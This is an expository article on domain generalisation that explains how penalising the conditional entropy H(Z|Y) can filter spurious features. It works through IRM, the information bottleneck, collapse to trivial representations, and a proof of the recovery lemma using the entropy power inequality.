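# Conditional entropy minimisation as a filter for spurious features in multi-domain learning

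## Training on several domains and the problem of spurious features

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source missing from the training set. Each source, such as a hospital, a country or a fixed camera, is called a *domain*. Most machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which isn't true when the test examples come from a new domain. A model often fails on a new domain because it has learned a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but is related to it differently elsewhere.

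Conditional entropy minimisation is one proposed remedy. In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) extended an existing multi-domain training method with a penalty on H(Z|Y), which measures how much the learned features Z vary among examples with the same label Y. They assumed that spurious features vary more within a class than the features worth keeping.

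### The task

The learner has labelled examples from m domains, D₁ to Dₘ. The model has two parts. A representation f maps an input X to a vector Z = f(X); in a neural network, f is everything before the last layer. A classifier g, usually that last linear layer, maps Z to a predicted label. Together they form the predictor h = g ∘ f. The test takes place on a further domain from which the learner has had no data, not even unlabelled inputs. (Domain adaptation, a neighbouring problem, allows unlabelled inputs from the test domain.)

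Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, define the goal as minimising the largest risk, or expected loss, over all the domains that could arise. No predictor can do well on this goal unless those domains are restricted in some way. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that for any two-class predictor, one can imagine a domain where every label is the opposite of what it predicts. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays fixed across domains, and in this literature it is the relation between certain features and the label.

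In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much worse an image classifier performs at locations it was not trained on. They trained it on photographs from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations. The species were largely the same throughout. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the difference.

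### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard illustration also goes back to Beery and colleagues, who showed that a commercial image-tagging service recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence and offered no "cow" tag for cattle on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then misclassifies a cow on sand. (Ahuja and colleagues credit Beery's paper with training such a cow-and-camel network, but its experiments were on the wildlife cameras.)

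The animal's shape is a *true invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in the training domains and in unseen ones. The background is a spurious feature, and how hard it is to detect depends on the training domains. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength suggests that it is unstable. Suppose instead that the figure is 90% in both countries. The background's relation to the label is then the same in every training domain and changes only in the unseen one, which makes the background a *spurious invariant feature*. Stability across the training domains cannot distinguish such a feature from shape.

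### Two training objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the domains and minimises the average risk:

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R^{(i)}(h), \qquad R^{(i)}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big],$$

where ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy. Any feature that lowers the average loss gains weight, whether or not its usefulness is stable, because pooling discards the record of which domain each example came from.

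Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes use of that record. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Taken literally, this is a nested problem, since checking each domain's constraint means solving a training problem of its own. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues:

$$\min_h \; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\,R^{(i)}(h) + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{t\,|\,t=1.0}\,R^{(i)}(t\cdot h)\big\|^2\Big].$$

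The first term is the ERM objective, up to a factor of m, and it keeps the predictor accurate. In the second term, t is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies the predictor's outputs. If h is optimal in domain i, making its outputs slightly larger or smaller cannot lower the risk there, so the slope of the risk with respect to t is zero. A nonzero slope means that a different classifier would have lower risk in that domain. The coefficient α controls how heavily the objective penalises nonzero slopes, and setting α = 0 recovers ERM.

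A small calculation shows the penalty at work. Take a classifier that uses the background alone, with as many cows as camels and two domains of equal size. Its output is +s for grass and −s for sand, so under cross-entropy the probability it assigns to the matching animal is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the background matches the animal in a fraction pᵢ of the pictures in domain i, the slope in that domain works out as

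$$s\,\big(\sigma(s) - p_i\big).$$

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.9, ERM gives σ(s) = 0.85, or s ≈ 1.73. The slopes in the two domains are then about +0.087 and −0.087. They average to zero, which is why ERM stops there, but the penalty is still positive because it squares each slope. The penalty is zero in both domains only at s = 0, where the classifier ignores the background.

If both fractions are 0.9, then at s = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 the predicted probability is exactly 0.9, both slopes are zero, and the penalty is zero even though the model makes full use of the background. Raising α changes nothing, because α multiplies zero. The invariance criterion compares domains, and the background predicts the label equally well in both, so this spurious feature passes for the same reason that a true invariant feature does.

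IRM can work where the domains do differ. Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75%.

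That case was designed to suit the method. The penalty used in practice is also weaker than the principle behind it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that on some very simple problems the linear form misses natural invariances and can generalise worse than ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) recounts a series of benchmark comparisons in which a well-tuned ERM baseline beat many of the specialised methods.

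### More domains, and their price

Adding a country where herds graze on dry sand would break the 90% pattern. The slopes would disagree again, and IRM could penalise the disagreement. The new domain has to differ from the old ones in the right respect, though. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make this precise for a linear model with Gaussian data in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* Their parameter γ measures how far the average spurious features move between domains when the invariant features are held fixed. At γ = 0, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. Above zero, a few very different domains can be more useful than many similar ones. In one of their settings, the number of examples needed falls as 1/γ², provided that the domains disturb every spurious direction, so doubling the separation cuts the requirement to a quarter.

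The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r suitably varied domains, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent directions it keeps). With d = 100 and r = 50, that is more than 52 domains. They call the result pessimistic and report that two domains were often enough in their experiments. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, consider the requirement a serious obstacle because the number of domains must grow in proportion to the dimension of the spurious features.

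Experiments on image benchmarks mostly show the same pattern. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) describes training the same network on one, two and three source domains, and on six obtained by blending the statistics of existing ones. The gap between test error and training error generally shrank as the number of domains increased. When the unseen domain was photographs or clip art, the trend was erratic or weak.

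Collecting data from more domains is expensive, however. Biologists visit the wildlife cameras every month to change batteries and memory cards, and experts then sort the pictures by hand, which Beery and colleagues say severely limits the scale of the data. Nguyen and colleagues consider it impractical to collect labelled data from all possible domains, and *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) also calls the assumption of "sufficient and diverse training domains", on which many guarantees rest, impractical. Very large training sets may not solve the problem either. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites evidence that large pretrained models often owe their apparent success on these tasks to contamination, meaning that their training data already covered the supposedly unseen domains.

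When the set of domains is fixed, removing a spurious feature that is invariant across them requires a criterion other than stability. The proposed criterion is the feature's variability, measured by entropy.

### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a discrete variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits if the logarithm has base 2:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

With cows and camels equally common, H(Y) = 1 bit.

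*Conditional entropy*, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, the entropy of the label given the background is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Conditional entropy depends on the order of the two variables. Let Z take four equally likely values, two of which occur only with cows and two only with camels. Then H(Y|Z) = 0, because Z determines the label Y, but H(Z|Y) = 1 bit, because two equally likely values of Z remain possible once the label is known.

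*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing the other, and it is the same in both directions:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|Y).$$

In the four-value example this is 1 − 0 = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

A network's representation is a vector of real numbers, so it calls for the continuous counterpart, *differential entropy*, which replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density:

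$$H(Z) = -\int p(z)\log_2 p(z)\,dz.$$

For a variable spread evenly over an interval of length a, the integral equals log₂ a, or 2 bits for a = 4. The papers on this subject use the symbol H for both kinds of entropy, which obscures two differences that matter when H(Z|Y) is part of a training loss.

Differential entropy can be negative. For a uniform distribution on an interval of length ½, it is −1 bit, and it decreases without bound as the interval shrinks.

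Differential entropy also depends on scale. Multiplying a one-dimensional Z by a constant c changes its entropy by log₂|c|, whether or not one conditions on the label. Dividing Z by ten therefore lowers its entropy by about 3.32 bits, and dividing a vector by ten lowers it by that amount for each coordinate. This reduction achieves nothing useful, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten gives the same predictions as before, and the mutual information between Z and Y does not change.

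### How much the invariant features tell

Ahuja and colleagues classify problems by whether spurious features carry information about the label that the true invariant features lack. Invariant features are *fully informative* if, in every domain, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once these features are known, so H(Y|X) equals the entropy of Y given the invariant features alone. They are *partially informative* if the rest of the input does add information in some domain.

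Salaudeen and Koyejo give a hospital example of the fully informative case. The task is to predict readmission, and each hospital is a domain. Severe illness makes readmission more likely and also lengthens the first stay. Length of stay therefore correlates with readmission, but it doesn't help a doctor predict readmission if they already know how severe the illness was. The cow and camel example is also fully informative as long as the annotator can see the animal, and Ahuja and colleagues believe that most datasets with human labels are too.

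In Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative. Because some labels are flipped, knowing the digit still leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. In the training domain where colour matches the label 90% of the time, knowing the colour as well reduces this to about 0.40 bits. A predictor that ignores colour therefore loses accuracy in training, as IRM did in the figures above.

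In the fully informative case, a classifier can ignore the spurious feature without losing accuracy, but training may still produce one that uses it. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two bits. The first always equals the label, and the second usually matches the first, though how often varies between domains. One classifier subtracts ½ from each bit, weights the results by 1 and 0.5, and predicts label 1 if their sum is at least zero. The first bit always determines the sign of the sum, so this classifier makes no errors in any training domain. A classifier with weights 1 and 0 makes no errors either, and both would remain error-free even with infinitely many domains of the same kind. Variation between domains helped identify the background as spurious when it was the only feature, but it no longer helps when another feature already determines the label.

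The extra weight does harm only if the second variable leaves its old range. If it takes the value −2 in a new domain while the first bit is 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75 and the prediction is wrong. This probably explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Salaudeen and Koyejo call the fully informative case easy and say that ERM suffices for bounded features, whereas Ahuja and colleagues list the same case as one where both ERM and IRM fail at classification.

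## Which conditional entropy does the filtering

Of the two conditional entropies that connect a representation Z with a label Y, only H(Z|Y) can filter out a spurious feature, though descriptions of the method sometimes name H(Y|Z) instead. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) gives them separate roles. H(Y|Z), the uncertainty left about the label, is the loss, which fits the model to the labels. H(Z|Y), the variation left within a class, is the regulariser, which limits what else the representation contains.

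### Minimising H(Y|Z)

Take a representation that holds only the true invariant features, Z_inv, and add a spurious feature, Z_sp. The uncertainty about the label falls by

$$H(Y|Z_{inv}) - H(Y|Z_{inv},Z_{sp}) = I(Y;Z_{sp}\,|\,Z_{inv}),$$

which is the information that the spurious feature adds about the label once one knows the invariant features. Mutual information is never negative, so

$$H(Y|Z_{inv},Z_{sp}) \le H(Y|Z_{inv}).$$

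Adding a feature therefore never raises H(Y|Z). If the invariant features are fully informative, adding the spurious feature leaves H(Y|Z) unchanged, so minimising H(Y|Z) gives no reason to drop it. If the invariant features are only partially informative, adding the spurious feature can lower H(Y|Z), which gives a reason to keep it, as with the colour in Colored MNIST.

Ordinary training already minimises this quantity. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, split the cross-entropy loss into two parts:

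$$L_{CE} = H(Y|Z) + D_{KL}\big(p(Y|Z)\,\|\,q(Y|Z)\big).$$

Here p(Y|Z) is the actual distribution of labels at each value of Z, and q(Y|Z) is the classifier's predicted distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures the mismatch between them and is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(Y|Z). Kirsch and colleagues add that the training error is at most 1 − e^(−L), where L is the cross-entropy measured with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a training error below 10%, though the bound doesn't cover error on a new domain. Cross-entropy training already pushes H(Y|Z) down, so an extra penalty on H(Y|Z) would mostly strengthen that effect.

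Entropy minimisation, an older technique, also differs from the filter. Engineers may use it in semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels, or in test-time adaptation, where they keep updating a trained model on unlabelled test inputs. It minimises H(Y|X), estimated as the entropy of the model's predicted label probabilities. This makes the predictions more confident but doesn't remove any features. Suppose a classifier that relies on the background gives a cow on sand a 0.9 probability of being a camel. The entropy of that prediction is 0.47 bits. Raising the probability to 0.99 lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits, but the classifier still misclassifies the cow.

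### Minimising H(Z|Y)

Adding the same spurious feature has the opposite effect on H(Z|Y):

$$H(Z_{inv},Z_{sp}\,|\,Y) = H(Z_{inv}|Y) + H(Z_{sp}\,|\,Z_{inv},Y).$$

The last term is the variation in the spurious feature that the label and the invariant features don't explain. For discrete features it is never negative, and it is zero only if the label and the invariant features determine the spurious feature. Pictures of cows have different backgrounds even when the animals have the same shape, so a representation that records both the shape and the background has a higher H(Z|Y) than one that records only the shape.

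The two-bit example of Ahuja and colleagues shows the difference numerically. Here the invariant bit, which always equals the label, is a fair coin flip, and the spurious bit agrees with the label with probability 0.9, the average in their simulations. They calculated H(Z) for representations that keep the invariant bit, the spurious bit or both. The table adds the two conditional entropies and a constant representation, which gives every input the same value. All values are in bits.

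| Representation Z | H(Z) | H(Y\|Z) | H(Z\|Y) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invariant bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious bit | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Both bits | 1.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

H(Y|Z) is zero both for the invariant bit alone and for the two bits together, so it cannot separate the representation that generalises from the one that also carries the spurious bit. H(Z|Y) does separate them, because it is 0 for the invariant bit alone and 0.469, the entropy of an event with probability 0.9, for the two bits together.

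But H(Z|Y) is also zero for the constant, because the constant never varies. A classifier given only the constant can only guess, so the filter also needs an accuracy term, H(Y|Z). With a weight β on the penalty, the sum H(Y|Z) + βH(Z|Y) is 0 for the invariant bit, 0.469(1 + β) for the spurious bit, 0.469β for both bits and 1 for the constant. The invariant bit has the lowest total for every β > 0.

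This result depends on the spurious bit varying more within a class than the invariant bit. In Colored MNIST the spurious bit, colour, varies less. The digit group (below five or not) and the colour can each be treated as one bit. Given the label, the digit group has about 0.81 bits of entropy because of the flipped labels, while the colour has 0.72 bits in one training domain and 0.47 in the other. Minimising H(Z|Y) while keeping one of the two bits would therefore keep the colour. Nguyen and colleagues' assumption about variation within a class excludes such cases.

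### How the two entropies are related

One identity connects all three columns of the table. It follows from setting the two forms of mutual information, H(Z) − H(Z|Y) and H(Y) − H(Y|Z), equal to each other:

$$H(Z|Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z) - H(Y).$$

For both bits together, H(Z|Y) = 1.469 + 0 − 1 = 0.469. The label entropy H(Y) depends only on the data, so the choice of representation cannot change it. Minimising H(Z|Y) is therefore the same as minimising H(Z) + H(Y|Z), and Nguyen and colleagues use this equivalence to implement their penalty. Their loss contains H(Y|Z), which probably explains some of the confusion about what the method minimises.

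The identity also shows which term does the filtering. Adding the spurious bit to the invariant bit raises H(Z) by 0.469 bits and leaves H(Y|Z) at zero, so the whole increase in H(Z|Y) comes from H(Z). The rival methods IB-ERM and IB-IRM apply their entropy penalty to H(Z) alone. The H(Y|Z) term matters when the choice is between the invariant bit and the spurious bit, because each has an entropy of 1 bit but only the invariant bit determines the label. The constant ties with the invariant bit because its H(Z) is 1 bit lower and its H(Y|Z) is 1 bit higher.

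### The information bottleneck

The penalty is a special case of an older idea, the *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed as a way to compress data while keeping what is relevant to a chosen variable. With the label as that variable, the problem is

$$\min_f \; I(X;Z) - \theta\, I(Y;Z), \qquad Z = f(X).$$

I(X;Z) measures how much information the representation contains about the input, and I(Y;Z) measures how much it contains about the label. θ sets the reward for each bit about the label relative to the penalty for each bit about the input.

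Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, replace I(X;Z) with the total entropy:

$$\min_f \; H(Z) - \theta\, I(Y;Z).$$

I(X;Z) can be read as the information needed to communicate the representation, and H(Z) as the information needed to store it. H(Z) exceeds I(X;Z) by H(Z|X), the randomness in the mapping from input to representation. If each input always produces the same discrete Z, H(Z|X) is zero, and penalising H(Z) is the same as penalising I(X;Z).

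Their algorithm for discrete data shows how this kind of compression can remove a spurious feature. It assigns each input x to the cluster t with the highest value of

$$\log q(t) - \theta\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|t)\big),$$

where q(t) is the share of inputs already in the cluster and q(y|t) is the distribution of labels there. The first term favours large clusters, so few clusters survive. The second keeps an input out of a cluster whose labels are distributed differently from its own. In the two-bit example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) both have label 1 with certainty. They score the same for every cluster and end up in the same one, which erases the spurious bit. In Colored MNIST, red and green images of the same digit have different label probabilities, so a large enough θ keeps them apart. The bottleneck merges inputs that predict the same label distribution in training, whether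 or not the features behind that prediction are stable. The algorithm remains in use for clustering: *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) applies it to data without labels, with the observed features taking the place of Y.

At θ = 1 the deterministic objective is H(Z) − I(Y;Z), which equals H(Z|Y). Nguyen and colleagues describe this as giving compression and accuracy equal weight, but equal weight leaves no net reward for accuracy. A bit that reveals the label raises both H(Z) and I(Y;Z) by one bit, so including it in the representation doesn't change the objective.

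For any θ above 1, substituting the identity into the objective gives

$$H(Z) - \theta I(Y;Z) = H(Z|Y) + (\theta-1)H(Y|Z) - (\theta-1)H(Y).$$

Dividing by θ − 1 and dropping the constant leaves

$$H(Y|Z) + \frac{1}{\theta-1}\,H(Z|Y),$$

a form that Kirsch and colleagues derive. Up to the mismatch term in the cross-entropy, ordinary training with a penalty βH(Z|Y) is thus a deterministic bottleneck with θ = 1 + 1/β. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to θ = 11, and a weight of 10 to θ = 1.1. CE-IRM adds the IRM penalty to such a loss, so its full objective sits above θ = 1 even though its entropy penalty, taken alone, sits exactly there.

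### Trivial solutions when the input determines the label

The bottleneck behaves oddly when Y is a deterministic function of X. Kolchinsky and colleagues believe that most real classification problems are like this. Even when the labels are noisy, each input usually appears only once in a training set, so it has only one label there.

A discrete representation can reveal no more about the label than its own entropy, and no more than the entropy of the label. For θ ≥ 1 it follows that

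$$\theta I(Y;Z) - H(Z) \le (\theta-1)\,I(Y;Z) \le (\theta-1)\,H(Y).$$

An exact copy of the label reaches this upper limit. It is therefore optimal for every θ above 1, so changing θ in that range does not produce representations with different degrees of compression. At θ = 1 the limit is zero, and every function of the label reaches it, including the copy, the constant and any grouping of classes. Kolchinsky and colleagues use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show how arbitrary such groupings can be. A representation that merges border collies with teapots can score as well as one that merges them with golden retrievers, because entropy does not depend on which classes resemble each other. The original bottleneck also allows random mixtures at θ = 1, such as copying the label with probability α and outputting zero otherwise.

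Kolchinsky and colleagues call the bottleneck objective a robust way to find the most compressed representation that loses no predictive information. The entropies depend only on the values that Z takes in the training data, not on which features the network used to compute them. A copy of the label seems suited to domain generalisation because it contains no background, but the network may still have used the background to compute it.

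In the two-bit example, if Z is the weighted sum that the classifier with weights 1 and 0.5 computes before its final decision, then Z takes two values within each class (0.25 and 0.75 when the label is 1). H(Z|Y) is 0.469 bits, so the penalty detects the spurious bit. If Z is instead the decision itself, 0 or 1, then Z equals the label on every training example. H(Z|Y) and H(Y|Z) are both zero, as they are for the invariant bit, but the decision is wrong when the second variable takes the value −2 in a new domain. The penalty can detect a spurious feature that leaves a trace in the representation, but not one whose trace an earlier nonlinear step has removed. The recovery theorem of Nguyen and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that Z is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, an assumption that a deep network need not satisfy.

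### Collapse to a constant

An accuracy term breaks the tie between the invariant bit and the constant only if it is strong enough. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) proves that the original objective, I(X;Z) − θI(Y;Z), fails for every θ up to 1. The representation gets its information about the label only through the input, so I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) and the objective cannot fall below zero. A constant attains zero, so no representation does better.

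Label noise raises the threshold that θ must exceed before a model learns anything. Wu and colleagues trained bottleneck models to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. The models performed at chance until θ reached 3.25, after which accuracy rose sharply. With heavier noise, the threshold could be about 500.

The same effect limits the weight on H(Z|Y). Suppose Z is the true digit, zeros and ones are equally common, and 20% of the labels are flipped. Then H(Y|Z) and H(Z|Y) are both 0.722 bits, so the total H(Y|Z) + βH(Z|Y) is 0.722(1 + β). A constant feature has a total of 1. Once β exceeds about 0.39, the constant has the lower total, even though the digit is the feature we want to keep. With 25% of the labels flipped, as in Colored MNIST, the limit is about 0.23. These limits apply to a noise-free feature, so large penalties are risky when labels are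 unreliable.

In theory, no finite β causes a collapse when the input determines the label, but training can still produce one. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on the ten handwritten digits with a noisy bottleneck of two units, varying the weight on I(X;Z) while holding the weight on I(Y;Z) at 1. They found only three types of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and a single cluster for everything. The single cluster should have appeared at a weight of 1 but appeared at about 0.45, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation.

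Continuous representations can also collapse despite the accuracy term, because a network can keep shrinking Z towards a point while the last layer's weights grow to compensate. Strouse and Schwab restrict their method to discrete representations for this reason. In a toy experiment, Kirsch and colleagues could reduce the entropy of a noise-free representation without affecting the training error until they reached the limits of floating-point arithmetic. When they added Gaussian noise, scaled to have zero entropy, the error rose as the entropy of the representation approached zero.

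The argument for filtering also depends on the noise. Without it, a spurious feature that is, within each class, uniform over an interval of length ½ and independent of the other features contributes −1 bit to H(Z|Y), so adding it to the representation would lower the penalty. Adding independent zero-entropy noise to each coordinate ensures that an extra feature's contribution is never negative, which is also true in the discrete case.

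## The recovery theorem and its proof

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, a suitable upper limit on H(Z|Y) forces the learner to return the true invariant feature without any of the spurious one. Lemma 1 shows that among all permitted mixtures of the two features, the unmixed invariant feature has the lowest H(Z|Y). Theorem 1 uses this minimum as the limit.

### The four assumptions

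Let Z_inv be the true invariant feature and Z_sp the spurious invariant feature. The argument is easiest to follow when each is a single real number.

1. Given the label, Z_inv and Z_sp are independent. Among pictures of cows, for example, the animal's shape gives no information about the background.
2. The invariant feature has the lower conditional entropy: H(Z_inv|Y) < H(Z_sp|Y).
3. The representation is a linear mixture, Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp, and Z_inv, Z_sp and Z all have variance 1 given the label.
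4. The invariance learner, such as IRM, returns a mixture of this kind for every upper limit on H(Z|Y).

The method is designed to address representations that mix true invariant features with spurious ones, which Nguyen and colleagues blame for the failure of IRM and similar methods on common classification tasks. Once the two features are added into one number, the last layer cannot separate them, because any weight it puts on Z also puts weight on the background. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only linear mixtures.

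The condition on the variances prevents the entropy from being lowered simply by scaling features down. Differential entropy depends on scale, so without the condition the entropy of aZ_inv would keep falling as a approached zero, and there would be no minimum. The condition also ensures that entropies are compared at a common scale.

Because both features have the same fixed variance, however, the assumption H(Z_inv|Y) < H(Z_sp|Y) concerns the shapes of their distributions within a class. It does not mean that backgrounds are more spread out than animal shapes. *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities* (Rioul, 2007) defines the "non-Gaussianness" of a variable as the amount by which its entropy falls short of that of a Gaussian with the same variance. This amount is never negative, and it is zero only for a Gaussian. At variance 1 the Gaussian's entropy is ½ ln(2πe) ≈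 1.419 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the feature with lower entropy is the less Gaussian one.

An invariant feature that is Gaussian in every class cannot satisfy the assumption, because no feature with variance 1 has higher entropy. If both features are Gaussian, all permitted mixtures are also Gaussian and have the same entropy, so the filter cannot distinguish between them.

### The entropy power inequality

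Lemma 1 rests on a classical result about sums of independent variables. If U and V are independent and λ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$H\big(\sqrt{\lambda}\,U + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,V\big) \;\ge\; \lambda H(U) + (1-\lambda)H(V).$$

The squares of the two coefficients sum to 1, so the mixture has variance 1 if U and V do. Under the inequality, mixing never lowers the entropy below the weighted average of the entropies of U and V. This fits the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, the distribution with the highest entropy for its variance.

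The name comes from an equivalent form, N(U + V) ≥ N(U) + N(V), where the *entropy power* N(U) = e^{2H(U)}/(2πe) is the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy as U. Shannon claimed this inequality in 1948, but his proof was incomplete, and Stam gave the first complete one in 1959. Many others have followed. *A simple proof of the entropy-power inequality* (Verdú and Guo, 2006) gives a two-page proof that uses the error of the best estimate of a signal received with Gaussian noise.

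Rioul (2016), in *Yet Another Proof of the Entropy Power Inequality*, needs only a change of variables. In one dimension, his argument starts from two independent standard Gaussians, G and G′. Suppose that U and V have continuous, positive densities. Then there are increasing functions φ and ψ such that φ(G) has the same distribution as U, and ψ(G′) the same distribution as V. Stretching a variable changes its entropy by the average logarithm of the stretch, so

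$$H(U) = H(G) + \mathbb{E}[\ln \varphi'(G)], \qquad H(V) = H(G) + \mathbb{E}[\ln \psi'(G')].$$

Now rotate the pair of Gaussians:

$$S = \sqrt{\lambda}\,G + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,G', \qquad T = -\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,G + \sqrt{\lambda}\,G'.$$

S and T are again independent standard Gaussians. Write M for the mixture √λ φ(G) + √(1−λ) ψ(G′). With T held fixed, M is an increasing function of S, and its slope is λφ′(G) + (1−λ)ψ′(G′). Therefore

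$$\begin{aligned}
H(M) &\ge H(M|T) \\
&= H(S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(\lambda\varphi'(G) + (1-\lambda)\psi'(G')\big)\big] \\
&\ge H(S) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\ln\varphi'(G)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln\psi'(G')] \\
&= \lambda H(U) + (1-\lambda)H(V).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because conditioning on T cannot raise the entropy. The third line holds because the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line uses H(S) = H(G). For variables whose densities are not continuous and positive, such as uniform variables, one can add a little Gaussian noise, apply the result and let the noise shrink to zero.

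The two sides can be equal only if φ′(G) and ψ′(G′) always agree. Since G and G′ are independent, both must then be the same constant, which makes U and V Gaussian with the same variance. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Conditions for equality and stability in Shannon's and Tao's entropy power inequalities*, prove that this is the only case of equality whenever both entropies are finite, even if the variances are infinite.

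### Lemma 1: the invariant feature has the lowest entropy

The variances restrict the coefficients. Independent variables have no covariance, so within any class

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z|Y) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_{inv}|Y) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_{sp}|Y) = a^2 + b^2.$$

Since Z also has variance 1, a² + b² = 1.

The entropy power inequality now applies within each class, with λ = a². If a or b is negative, one can move the minus sign into the feature, because reversing a variable's sign leaves its entropy unchanged. (If a or b is zero, the result holds trivially.) Averaging over the classes gives

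$$H(Z|Y) \ge a^2 H(Z_{inv}|Y) + b^2 H(Z_{sp}|Y).$$

Replacing a² with 1 − b² gives

$$H(Z|Y) \ge H(Z_{inv}|Y) + b^2\,\big[H(Z_{sp}|Y) - H(Z_{inv}|Y)\big].$$

The bracket is positive by assumption, so H(Z|Y) is strictly greater than H(Z_inv|Y) for any nonzero b and equal to it when b = 0. The minimum is therefore at b = 0, which completes the proof.

With b = 0, a can be either 1 or −1. The negative solution, Z = −Z_inv, is harmless because the last layer can reverse the sign of its weight and make the same predictions.

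If the spurious feature had the lower conditional entropy, the same argument would put the minimum at a = 0. The proof also requires the features to be independent given the label, not just uncorrelated. Within each class, let W be uniform and N Gaussian, independent and each with variance 1. Let Z_inv = 0.8W + 0.6N and Z_sp = 0.6W − 0.8N. These features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and Z_inv has the lower entropy because it contains less of the Gaussian. But the permitted mixture 0.8Z_inv + 0.6Z_sp equals W, which has lower entropy than either feature. Minimising the entropy would then select a representation that depends on the background.

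Lemma 1 has a precedent in blind source separation, the problem of recovering independent signals, such as voices, from recordings that mix them. In *Mixing and non-mixing local minima of the entropy contrast*, Vrins, Pham and Verleysen describe as well known the result that, for sources of equal variance, the lowest-entropy mixture is the lowest-entropy source. The lemma applies this result within each class. Source separation normally aims to recover every source, but domain generalisation needs the lowest-entropy source to be the invariant one.

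### A uniform feature mixed with a Gaussian one

Suppose that, within each class, Z_inv is uniform and Z_sp is Gaussian, both with variance 1. Their means may differ between classes, which is how they predict the label, but shifting a mean doesn't change the entropy.

A uniform variable with variance 1 covers an interval of length √12 ≈ 3.464, so H(Z_inv|Y) = ln 3.464 ≈ 1.242 nats. For the Gaussian, H(Z_sp|Y) ≈ 1.419 nats. The invariant feature therefore has the lower conditional entropy, as required, by about 0.176 nats.

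An equal mixture has a² = b² = ½, and the lemma gives

$$H(Z|Y) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1.242) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.419) \approx 1.331 \text{ nats}.$$

This is 0.088 nats more than the invariant feature has on its own. The inequality is strict because the uniform feature is not Gaussian, and the margin is wide. Numerical integration gives an entropy of about 1.416 nats for the equal mixture, almost as high as that of the Gaussian alone. The entropy-power form of the inequality gives a lower bound of 1.338 nats, only slightly better than the form used in the lemma.

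Vrins and colleagues examined the same pair of distributions. They estimated the entropy of each mixture from 1,000 samples while varying the proportions. The only minima were at the uniform source (with either sign), and the maxima were at the Gaussian source.

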